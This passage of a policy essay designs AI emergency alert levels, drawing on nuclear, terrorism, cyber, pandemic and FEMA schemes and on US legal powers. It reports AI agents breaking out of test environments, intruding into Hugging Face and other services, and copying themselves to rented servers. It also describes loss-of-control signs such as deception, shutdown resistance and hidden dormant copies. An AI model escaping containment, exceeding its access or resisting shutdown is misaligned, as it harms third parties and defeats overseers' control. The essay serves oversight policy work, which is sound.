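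Operators could argue at length over a phrase like "declined substantially", so they work mainly from emergency action levels, a list of instrument readings and observable conditions that each plant prepares in advance. Under the standard scheme, a projected radiation dose of 10 millirem at the edge of the site, about as much as a chest X-ray, means an alert. A dose of 100 millirem means a site area emergency, and 1,000 means a general emergency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also starts to advise evacuation or sheltering at 1,000 millirem, so a general emergency begins at the dose where its main action makes sense.

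According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nuclear plant staff have 15 minutes from the first indications of an event to classify it and declare the emergency, and another 15 to notify the state and surrounding counties. They must notify the NRC within an hour. The plant notifies the state and counties first because they have the authority to protect the public. Declaring the emergency and notifying them can take half an hour, whereas the fastest reporting deadline in current AI law is 24 hours.

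Staff at a nuclear plant classify the emergency, and state and local authorities decide how to protect the public, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Plans cover evacuation and sheltering within about 10 miles of the plant, and checks on food and water within 50 miles. State officials can extend these measures beyond those zones.

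Louisiana's emergency office, GOHSEP, tells residents in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels* that they don't need to take any action during an unusual event or an alert, the two lowest classes of nuclear plant emergency. But an alert is a reason to send responders to their posts in case conditions get worse, which the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* calls "precautionary staffing".

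Because the lower emergency classes require little response, plants declare them readily. In 2013, American plants declared 29 unusual events, three alerts, and nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. With about a hundred reactors, that is roughly one declaration a year for every three reactors, which is often enough to exercise the notification system without alarming nearby residents.

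### The colour-coded terrorism alert

The Homeland Security Advisory System, which President George W. Bush created in March 2002, had five colours, from green for a low risk of terrorist attack to red for a severe one. Officials were supposed to weigh how credible, specific and imminent a threat was and how grave its consequences could be, but they had no thresholds for any of these.

The presidential directive suggested measures for federal agencies at each colour, including closing government buildings at red. But when the colour changed, the public seldom heard where the danger was or what to do differently.

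The levels also got stuck. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from the UK after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It then kept all commercial aviation at orange until it abolished the system in April 2011, by which time travellers had no way to tell orange from normal conditions.

The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has no permanent level. The Department of Homeland Security issues alerts about particular threats, with advice on what people can do, and each alert expires on a set date unless officials extend it. The department issued no alerts for more than four years, and in December 2015 it added a milder product, the bulletin, for general trends. It is unclear from the public record whether no threat in those years met the test or the test was too demanding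 to be useful.

### Who leads at each level

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has sorted cyberattacks into six categories since 2018. Their strength is that each comes with a lead.

| Category | Typical attack | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers, through the crisis committee COBR, while the NCSC coordinates the agencies |
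| 2 Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population | NCSC, which can escalate to COBR |
| 3 Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government | NCSC |
| 4 Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation | NCSC or law enforcement, depending on the case |
| 5 Moderate | An attack on a small organisation | Law enforcement |
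| 6 Localised | An attack on an individual | Usually the local police |

A small firm that loses its files to criminals therefore deals with the police, and ministers step in only at the top of the scale. The category definitions include much less detail about actions and don't specify when a category ends. The categories also cover only attacks, so the faulty hospital model would not fit any of them. WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts in 2017, counted as category 2 on an earlier version of the scale.

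China's 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents has four coloured warnings (red, orange, yellow and blue) for incidents that may be coming, and four response levels for incidents that have happened. This distinction would help with AI because an official can issue a red warning without claiming that anyone has suffered harm.

At Level I, the most serious, a national command takes charge and the affected provinces and ministries staff their offices around the clock. The province or ministry concerned runs a Level II response, and local bodies handle lower-level responses under their own plans. Under the plan, the national emergency office proposes ending a Level I response and the command approves it, while the body that started a Level II response decides when to end it. An investigation should normally follow within 30 days. The plan does not specify what evidence would justify ending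 a response.

### The pandemic emergency

Until recently the International Health Regulations had a single alert level, the public health emergency of international concern. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though not the United States, added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". The head of the World Health Organization can declare one when a communicable disease qualifies for the lower level and is spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require closer international coordination that involves whole governments.

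The words "high risk" allow a declaration before hospitals are full. But the new tier allows few actions that the old one did not, so for now it mainly signals urgency. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. The agreement needs 60 ratifications before it takes effect.

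### Published alert levels for AI

Few published proposals tie AI alert levels to government actions. One defines colour-coded levels without assigning actions to them, another lists actions but gives no usable criteria for entering each level, and most of the rest concern companies.

#### Warning levels without actions

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed the numbers and colours of the US cyber schema. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and their levels track seven warning signs, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources:

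- **Level 0 (white):** nobody has observed any of the signs.
- **Level 1 (green):** the signs appear only in research.
- **Level 2 (yellow):** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same sign.
- **Level 3 (orange):** incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, or two signs appear in one system.
- **Level 4 (red):** incidents are widespread, three signs appear in one case, the system hides what it is doing, and someone has suffered measurable harm.
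- **Level 5 (black):** controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

The levels describe the state of the world, like a terrorism threat level, rather than a single event. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, Verma says the aim is to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. The framework doesn't specify who should do this or what measures they should take, although the institute plans to publish ways of reducing the risk.

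Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their wording makes it hard to work out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a test. If that counts as research, the world could still be at Level 2. If it counts as real use, the similar incidents at Anthropic and Google point to Level 3. Someone could even argue for Level 4, because it is unclear from the text whether all of that level's conditions must hold at once.

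The world cannot return to Level 0 because researchers have already observed all seven signs and the scale has no rule that lets observations lapse after some period.

#### Actions without entry conditions

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest list of government actions but covers only catastrophic cases. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to oversee.

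| Class | If the system is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools to counter the rogue system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, checkpoints that need human approval |
| 1 | Shutting down networks or parts of them, denying the system computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing power |
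| 2 | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The accidental measures are circuit breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Engineers install them beforehand, they trip automatically, and operators can reset them quickly. The adversarial measures are deliberate steps that need approval at progressively higher levels, up to the highest political authority for Class 2. That caution is understandable, since Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to disrupt medicine, food and water for perhaps billions of people.

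The framework's weakness is that it defines the classes by the response. An incident belongs in Class 1 if it is severe enough to merit real restrictions on critical infrastructure, but that is the judgement officials need help making. The clearest boundary is physical, because Class 0 measures don't extend beyond a single data centre. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and without them nobody can tell when to enter a class.

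#### China's guide for AI services

TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the grading criteria include the importance of the affected services and data and the size of business losses. Providers are meant to prepare emergency measures for each category and level.

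The clearest consequence of an alert level is how quickly a provider must report the incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, incidents at "Level 3 and above" require immediate reporting, while the others follow a routine procedure. Chinese emergency plans usually give the most severe incidents the lowest number, so probably only the mildest level follows the routine procedure.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* adds possible measures, such as suspending access to a dangerous model or having cloud providers cut off the hardware that a spreading model needs. But it groups them by phase of the emergency, from prevention to recovery, so it does not show which extra measures a more serious incident would require.

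#### Tiers for companies, and red lines

AI companies have more experience with levels that set a response in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes categories of expected harm that determine beforehand which safeguards a company will apply. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. These tiers mostly concern a model's capabilities before anything has gone wrong, and the company carries out the response.

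The think tank Chatham House suggests that governments agree on red lines in advance. Crossing one would let international organisations use crisis tools they had already prepared, which amounts to a scale with one level. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols. Both proposals leave the levels for others to define.

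### An illustrative scale

The table below is an illustration, not an existing or proposed government scale, and its numbers are invented. Meeting any one of a level's entry conditions is enough to activate that level.

| Level | Entry condition | Lead | Actions | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Watch | An agent breaks its limits, but its developer has it back under control; or complaints about one model version run at twice the normal rate for a week | Duty officer at the AI regulator | Call the developer the same day; ask other developers whether they have seen the problem | The developer has explained the cause, and a week passes without a repeat |
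| 2 Alert | One model's fault disrupts ten or more hospitals, or a comparable service; or someone steals an advanced model's weights | Head of the AI regulator | Within an hour, hold a call with the developer, the ministry concerned and the cyber agency; list every customer; press for the old version of a faulty model | The fault is gone everywhere, and complaints stay normal for three days; for stolen weights, a named agency takes over the long-term work |
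| 3 Emergency | A Level 2 disruption lasts 24 hours without a fix; or a model is running where its developer cannot shut it down | National crisis coordinator | Staff a crisis centre day and night; have cloud companies find and cut off copies; warn other countries; tell affected people what to do | Services run normally for a week, and outside experts find no running copies for two weeks; then Level 2 |
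| 4 National emergency | Responders can no longer cope with the deaths or lost services; or copies keep spreading after cloud companies act | Head of government | All Level 3 actions; run essential services by hand; restrict networks or data centres | Responders cope for a week without emergency measures; then Level 3 |

In the hospital case, the event would go straight to Level 2 when the developer reported it on Monday afternoon, because sixty hospitals are working on paper, even though no patient has been harmed. If the old version were running again by Tuesday morning, the event would stay at Level 2. If the developer were abroad and refused to withdraw the update, the event would reach Level 3 on Tuesday afternoon and the crisis coordinator would take over. Some actions at the upper levels would need legal powers that a government may not have.

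The model that copied itself to rented servers would start at Level 3, though it scored lowest on the cyber calculator. It matters most whether its developer can shut it down, which the developer should be able to determine within minutes. Anthropic's 20 visa applications would be a Level 1 event.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would not register on the scale, because no service had failed and no model was out of control. A new row could cover them, but the next unexpected problem would probably fall outside that row too. Nuclear schemes handle this by letting the person in charge use their own judgment to declare an emergency when the listed conditions do not fit.

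The numbers would need testing too. Ten hospitals are a small fraction of those in Germany but could be most of those in Estonia. A government could apply the table to past events and count how many reach each level. If dozens reached Level 3 in a year, the threshold would be too low.

### Lowering the level

An alert level should be easier to raise than to lower. Suppose a faulty model raises reports of lost appointments at the national patient-safety office from the normal 10 a day to an average of 20. If officials raise the alert on any day with 20 or more reports and lower it on any day with fewer, chance variation will switch the alert on or off about every second day while the fault continues.

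Setting a lower threshold for ending an alert than for declaring it solves this. Suppose the alert ends only after three consecutive days with fewer than 15 reports. If reports arrive independently, a fault that is still causing 20 a day would meet this condition by chance about once in two and a half years. Once the fault is gone and the average is back to 10, the alert would end after about four days. Thermostats work the same way, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it does not keep turning on and off.

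Costs also justify a lower threshold for standing down than for activating. In the earlier example, activating the crisis arrangements cost $1 million and could prevent a net loss of $49 million, so it was worth doing at a probability above 2%. Keeping a team together for one more day might cost only $100,000. If standing down too early would forfeit the same $49 million, the team should stay until the probability falls below about 0.2%.

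That reasoning holds only if the response is cheap to continue. If keeping hospitals off their software costs $5 million a day, another day is worth it only when the risk is above about 9%. Officials can therefore often lift a costly restriction well before they stop monitoring.

Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system that resists control could hide dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart when networks reopen. Officials who lifted restrictions before removing the threat would then have to start over. A week without reports is also weaker evidence than usual that the threat is gone, because a hidden system produces none either. Officials would need positive evidence that the system is gone, such as a search of the places where copies could run. Under the October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies, companies should similarly verify and strengthen containment before they let agents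 resume work.

Lowering an alert level sometimes requires a different measure from the one used to raise it. The EPA bases its evacuation advice on the radiation dose over four days, but it bases its advice on whether people can live in an area on the dose over a year, with a limit of 2 rem (2,000 millirem) in the first year. Ground that gives off 20 millirem a day would expose people to 80 millirem in four days, far too little to justify an urgent evacuation. Over a year, ignoring radioactive decay, it would expose them to 7.3 rem, so families who had already left should not move back. Similarly, a hospital might keep using a model with a small known fault for one night, but should not return to it permanently after an emergency until the developer has fixed it.

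A strict test for lowering a level can also leave it in force for years, as happened with the orange alert at American airports. Expiry dates guard against this. For example, the WHO's temporary recommendations during a health emergency lapse after three months unless it renews them. But an expiry date ends the response by default, which is dangerous if a model may still be running somewhere. One answer is to let public warnings and restrictions on uninvolved companies expire automatically, but continue the search for copies until the lead certifies that the exit condition has been met.

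The threat from stolen weights may never end, because nobody can confirm that the thief has deleted every copy. An alert that lasted as long as the threat could stay in force permanently, so the illustrative Level 2 ends when a named agency takes over the long-term work. Similarly, a US cyber coordination group dissolves once a single agency can manage what remains.

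## Automatic triggers or human judgment

An entry condition, such as ten disrupted hospitals, can either activate the crisis arrangements automatically or alert an official, who then decides whether to activate them. Lawyers discuss the same choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, while the person who applies a standard to the facts decides afterwards what it requires.

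Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose a rule for AI emergencies costs $2 million to write and $10,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule saves $90,000 per use, so it recovers its extra $1.8 million drafting cost after 20 uses. On these figures, a standard would be cheaper for a government that expects three AI emergencies in a decade, while a rule would be cheaper for one that sorts a hundred incident reports a month.

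That calculation leaves out delay. If officials need four more hours to apply a standard than a rule, and each hour of delay adds $500,000 in harm, the rule saves more than $2 million the first time they use it.

Kaplow also treats complexity as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can have half a dozen conditions, and a standard can be as short as the word "emergency".

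### The case for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger takes effect without a meeting, which is why nuclear operators can classify an accident from instrument readings within 15 minutes. It is also predictable. If developers know that officials will arrive within an hour of a theft of model weights, they can prepare the people and records the officials will want. A minister who worries about frightening investors cannot delay the response by postponing a decision, although companies may lobby harder while the government is writing the rule.

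Any automatic trigger will cover some events it should not and miss others it should cover. A threshold of ten affected hospitals, for example, would activate crisis arrangements for a trivial fault at ten hospitals but not for a deadly one at nine.

#### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank has tried an automatic trigger for pandemic funding. Funds had arrived slowly during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so in 2016 the bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), one part of the facility was insurance worth up to $425 million, which the bank obtained in 2017 by selling bonds to investors and signing similar contracts, called swaps, with insurers. Donor countries paid the premiums. If an outbreak met preset conditions, money from the investors and insurers went to the poorest countries.

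For a coronavirus, an outbreak had to meet all six of these conditions:

- at least 250 cases;
- at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that the World Bank serves;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases in developing countries, as calculated by an independent company, AIR Worldwide.

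COVID-19 met them in spring 2020. The maximum payment for a coronavirus was all of the riskier $150 million class of insurance and 16.67% of the safer $275 million class, or $195.84 million. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* dates the start of the outbreak to 31 December 2019. Counting from then, the wait breaks down as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
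|---|---|---|
| Compulsory 12-week wait | 31 December to 24 March | 84 |
| Until cases met the growth condition | 24 to 31 March | 7 |
| Measuring the growth and reporting it | 31 March to 17 April | 17 |
| Dividing the money among 64 countries | 17 to 27 April | 10 |
| **Total** | | **118** |

The countries had received all the money by 30 September. The measurement was slow by design, because AIR Worldwide needed data from two successive weeks and published its result three days later. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reported that an earlier calculation had found the bonds had not yet triggered.

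The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases when the outbreak met the conditions, 0.62% of the reported global total, so by that measure the money was early. But they had 35,195 cases by 24 April, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020), so the number grew more than sevenfold while the calculation and allocation were still under way.

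The bonds had already drawn criticism for failing to pay out during the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018 (Profit, *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries*, 2020). The insurance was for outbreaks that crossed borders, and that epidemic stayed almost entirely inside the Democratic Republic of Congo. The facility's other part, a cash fund, did pay. A committee on which three donor countries had votes decided on its payments, and the money moved within days of approval. The fund gave $11.4 million for one Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the next in 2019. The comparison favours human judgment, although the World Bank does not say how long the committee took to approve the payments.

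The delay came from the choice of conditions, and above all from requiring all of them. If each of six conditions had a 90% chance of being met in time during a real crisis, independently of the others, the chance of all six being met in time would be only 53%. If any one were enough, the system would almost never miss a crisis, but it would raise more false alarms. With a 2% chance of a false alarm from each condition in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 11%. Investors who lose their money in a false alarm will want strict conditions, but a government that only has to convene a meeting can accept looser ones.

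### The case for judgment

People can respond to events that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and they can weigh poor data instead of waiting for better. American disaster aid combines such judgment with a numerical measure. Under the Stafford Act, the president "may" declare a major disaster if a governor requests it and the damage exceeds what state and local governments can handle. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) only makes a recommendation.

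When a governor requests a major disaster declaration, FEMA first divides the cost of repairing public facilities by the state's population. The rule, eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, calls $1 per person an "indicator" that the disaster might warrant federal aid. The figure rises with consumer prices and has been $2.01 since October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*.

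FEMA's damage indicator is $2.01 per resident, or $20.1 million in a state of 10 million people. Suppose a tornado does $8 million of damage in a town of 20,000 in that state. The damage comes to $0.80 for each resident of the state but $400 for each resident of the town. FEMA can still recommend aid, because the rule requires it to consider concentrated local damage, along with insurance and other recent disasters. An automatic trigger based on the state average would rule out that aid.

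#### A figure the president may ignore

The president can also refuse aid to a state whose damage is far above the threshold. In July 2026 President Trump rejected requests for $227 million from New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island after a February snowstorm. *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states* (Frank, 2026) reports that FEMA's own estimates put all four above the threshold. New Jersey had $84.4 million of eligible damage against a threshold of about $18.5 million, and Rhode Island had $19 million, roughly ten times its threshold. The same week, the president approved aid for Louisiana, where the damage roughly equalled the threshold.

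There may be good reasons for the difference. FEMA said that snowstorm damage must be "genuinely extraordinary" and that East Coast states should generally manage major snowstorms themselves. Critics attributed the difference to party politics. Outsiders cannot tell from the numbers which explanation is right, because the law lets the president depart from them without explaining why. The governors could only ask the president to reconsider, and Frank (2026) reports in *Democratic governors appeal Trump’s denial of disaster aid* that they had done so by August.

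The bonds paid out late, but anyone could look up why. The reason given for the refusal was too general for any state to have used it to predict the outcome.

### Why AI is harder to put into a rule

An automatic trigger must be based on something measurable. Nuclear operators have radiation monitors, and FEMA has repair estimates that its staff can check on site. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is or how far it has escaped control. Recent American proposals for emergency shutdown powers depend on phrases such as "serious and immediate danger", which Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* calls standards of judgment rather than measurements.

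A test before release could supply a number for an automatic trigger, but only if it measures the relevant risk. China already requires some providers of generative AI to pass a security assessment before release. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), they must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and are adequately reliable. A model could meet these requirements and still be able to break out of a test environment.

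#### The developer holds the data

Whoever collects the figures can influence them. Suppose the government activates its crisis arrangements when a developer's agents break out in more than 0.05% of test runs. In one month, 12 of 10,000 runs end in a break-out, which is 0.12%. If the company also counts 20,000 short, simple runs that gave the agents no reason to break out, the rate falls to 0.04%, below the threshold, although the company has falsified nothing and the agents are as dangerous as before.

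A standard does not remove this problem, because an official who has to judge whether a model is dangerous will probably rely on a briefing from its developer, which knows more and can choose what to emphasise. Bureau of AI makes a similar point about audits, calling a reviewer who sees only what the laboratory selects "external but not independent". Either approach needs officials or independent inspectors who can read the logs themselves and choose which test runs count.

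#### Thresholds go out of date

FEMA can adjust its damage figure every year because economists measure consumer prices, but no comparable index exists for AI capabilities. The training threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, will cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and it could miss a dangerous model that needed less computing. Legislators expected some of this, and according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the state's technology department may advise them on changing which companies the bill covers as the technology advances.

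An outdated threshold may stay in place even after officials recognize the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) reports that FEMA and congressional auditors have both found the disaster-aid thresholds too low, and that FEMA has repeatedly suspended plans to change them after heavy criticism. A council that the president appointed recommended higher thresholds again in May.

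New capabilities can also fall outside every threshold, as the models' cryptographic discoveries did in 2026.

### Mixed designs

Governments can use automatic triggers for steps that are urgent, are easy to measure or require few resources, and leave the other steps to officials.

#### Convene automatically, declare by choice

In this design, a measured condition triggers only a meeting, and officials then decide whether to declare an emergency or use special powers. The government can set the trigger low because calling a meeting takes little effort. The proposed FRONTIER Act in Congress similarly separates reporting from action. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four triggers for incident reports do not require any harm, but the government could act only on large events.

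FEMA's advisers have proposed the opposite order, in which the president would still choose whether to declare a disaster, but a formula based on the hazard and the affected population would then set the payment. Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act* says the money would go to state treasuries within 30 days of a declaration. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) calls this a "parametric" trigger, because payment depends on measurements such as wind speed or an earthquake's magnitude. The idea is controversial among disaster experts. Wind speed alone can be a poor guide to damage, because a weak hurricane that stalls over a city may do more harm than a powerful one that strikes an empty coast.

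This order would suit compensation for AI incidents. Once officials had declared an emergency over the faulty hospital model, each hospital could receive a fixed sum for every day it worked with paper records, without first proving its losses.

#### Activate unless someone publishes a reason not to

A stronger version opens the crisis centre as soon as an event meets the condition, unless a named official cancels the activation and publishes the reasons within, say, 24 hours. Under such a rule, the president would have had to explain why Louisiana's damage was enough but Rhode Island's, at ten times the threshold, was not.

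The official's explanation should have to identify which measurement was misleading and what evidence showed this. Some reasons would need to stay secret for a while. In the cryptographic case, for example, a full explanation might have helped attackers. The official could send such an explanation to a legislative committee and publish it later.

The record of cancellations would also help the government correct the trigger. If officials cancelled 18 of 20 activations in a year because the agents had never left the test environment, the government could rewrite the trigger to exclude such cases. If the reasons had little in common, the officials might simply be reluctant to act.

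#### Let the powers expire

Braver and Somin argue that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will" (chapter summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries that fear of an AI catastrophe will make officials used to invoking such powers before any actual emergency. Triggers that activate before harm occurs make this concern more pressing, because some emergencies declared this way will never happen.

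An expiry date limits the damage only if someone other than the original decision-maker has to approve an extension. A national emergency under US law lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. An order to shut down an AI model could instead lapse after 14 days unless a court or the legislature extended it.

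### The July break-in under three designs

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was ambiguous in a way that makes it hard to choose between automatic triggers and human judgment. OpenAI's agents were on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They used exposed logins to enter at least four other services and targeted a customer of another AI company. But no essential service failed, and OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents whenever it noticed them.

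A pure rule might open a crisis centre once an AI agent has been outside its developer's control for 24 hours. Under pure judgment, a national crisis coordinator would open the centre whenever they thought it right. A mixed design could have two steps. First, a serious intrusion at a major AI platform would automatically trigger a call with every frontier developer. Then, if a developer confirmed that its agents were responsible, the crisis centre would open unless the coordinator published reasons not to open it.

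| | Pure rule | Pure judgment | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four days | The agents meet the condition after one day, but nobody reports it | The coordinator knows nothing | Nothing happens |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack | No activation, because no developer has reported a missing agent | The coordinator probably leaves it to the cyber agency | A call that day; each developer must check its own agents' logs |
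| 21 July: OpenAI announces that its agents did it | Depends on what "control" means | Depends on the coordinator | The centre opens, or the coordinator explains why not |

The rule does not settle this case because the word "control" is ambiguous. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control, because it could have switched the agents off at any time. An official could answer that a company cannot control what it does not know about. A more precise rule would settle the case, but its drafters would have needed to foresee the situation.

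With judgment alone, the coordinator could respond sensibly on 21 July, but two reasonable people could disagree. One might see a finished incident that the companies were already cleaning up, while another might worry that the same thing was happening elsewhere. Both would depend mainly on OpenAI for the facts.

The mixed design would not have shortened the four days, because the government can't convene a call about an intrusion that nobody has noticed. At best it would have saved the five days between the two announcements, if the direct question on 16 July had led OpenAI to check its logs sooner. It would also bring developers into many calls about ordinary hacking, and they might stop taking them seriously.

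Its advantage is clearest on 21 July. The coordinator could reasonably decline to open the centre if the agents had stopped and Hugging Face had replaced the stolen passwords, but the published reasons would also have to cover whether other developers had found agents doing the same thing. Models from Anthropic and Google also broke into outside organisations during tests.

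## Who has the authority to activate crisis mode

The national crisis coordinator in the last example is fictional. In the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia, several offices share authority over an AI incident. Some can rate it, and others can convene ministries, declare an emergency or give orders to a company. The government institutes that test AI models know the most about those models, but outside the EU they can only advise.

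### United States

#### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing centre at NIST, examines models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them to submit or withdraw one. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that sets up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). Developers can give the government access 30 days before release, and officials will use a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Such reviews could catch a model that is unusually good at hacking but would probably miss the hospital model's trouble with dates.

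CISA rates cyber incidents, and its parent department can join with one other agency to request a Unified Coordination Group. CISA can also give orders, but only to other civilian federal agencies. On the day the SolarWinds campaign became public, CISA ordered those agencies to disconnect the affected software. The National Security Agency has a similar power over military and intelligence systems. In the hospital case, if CISA treated the wrong dates as a threat to the information of federal veterans' hospitals, it could probably order them to stop using the faulty model, but private hospitals could ignore the order.

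#### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that he had not said what powers it would have.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who is a vice chair; Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who has run the federal personnel office. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. That opened a 120-day window, ending around 12 February 2027, to settle how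 the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to the White House, members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

The public accounts of the charter mention no power to declare an emergency or to give orders to a company. A president cannot create such a power by setting up a committee. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The task force can therefore use only the powers its members' agencies already have, or those the president may lawfully delegate.

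Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies and does not regulate anyone. Michael's department is a large customer, which gives it influence over companies that want its contracts. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Companies may comply with requests anyway, as they reportedly did when the administration asked them to pause cryptographic research. Foreign developers, and American ones that have fallen out with the White House, have less reason to comply.

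#### What the president could declare

The president has real emergency powers, though Congress wrote them for other problems.

| Law | What the president must find | What it would permit against an AI system | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | A national emergency, which the Act does not define | Nothing by itself; it unlocks more than a hundred powers in other laws | The president must name the powers he will use |
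| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Freezing a foreign developer's assets and banning Americans from dealing with it | It hardly fits an American model on American servers |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | That an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure | Putting government orders for computing power or repair work ahead of other customers; collecting information from companies | No express power to shut down a product |
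| Stafford Act (1988) | That states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe | Money, staff and equipment for the places affected | No power over the developer |

IEEPA would suit the hospital case if a foreign developer refused to withdraw the update. The president could declare a national emergency and forbid American software and cloud companies to deal with the developer. But hospitals would then lose the model, because a ban cannot make the developer restore the old version. Courts might also block the ban. In 2020 federal judges blocked an IEEPA ban on TikTok, partly because the Act exempts informational materials, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt too.

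For an American model, the Defense Production Act is the closest thing to a general power over industry. Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make developers report on their largest models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lawyer could argue that the Act's power to allocate "facilities" lets the president take computing capacity away from a dangerous model. That would be a novel reading, and the developer would probably sue. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

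The Stafford Act covers two kinds of declaration. A "major disaster" must be a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion, so a software fault would not normally qualify. An "emergency" is any occasion when the president decides that federal help is needed, including help to avert a catastrophe, so the president could declare one over the hospitals on Monday, before anyone was hurt. Federal aid for each emergency is limited to $5 million unless the president decides that more is necessary and reports this to Congress. These definitions can be interpreted broadly. In 2020 Trump approved major disaster declarations for every state because of COVID-19, although the definition does not list epidemics.

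None of the four laws gives the president a plain power to order an American company to switch off its model.

#### Who could carry out an order

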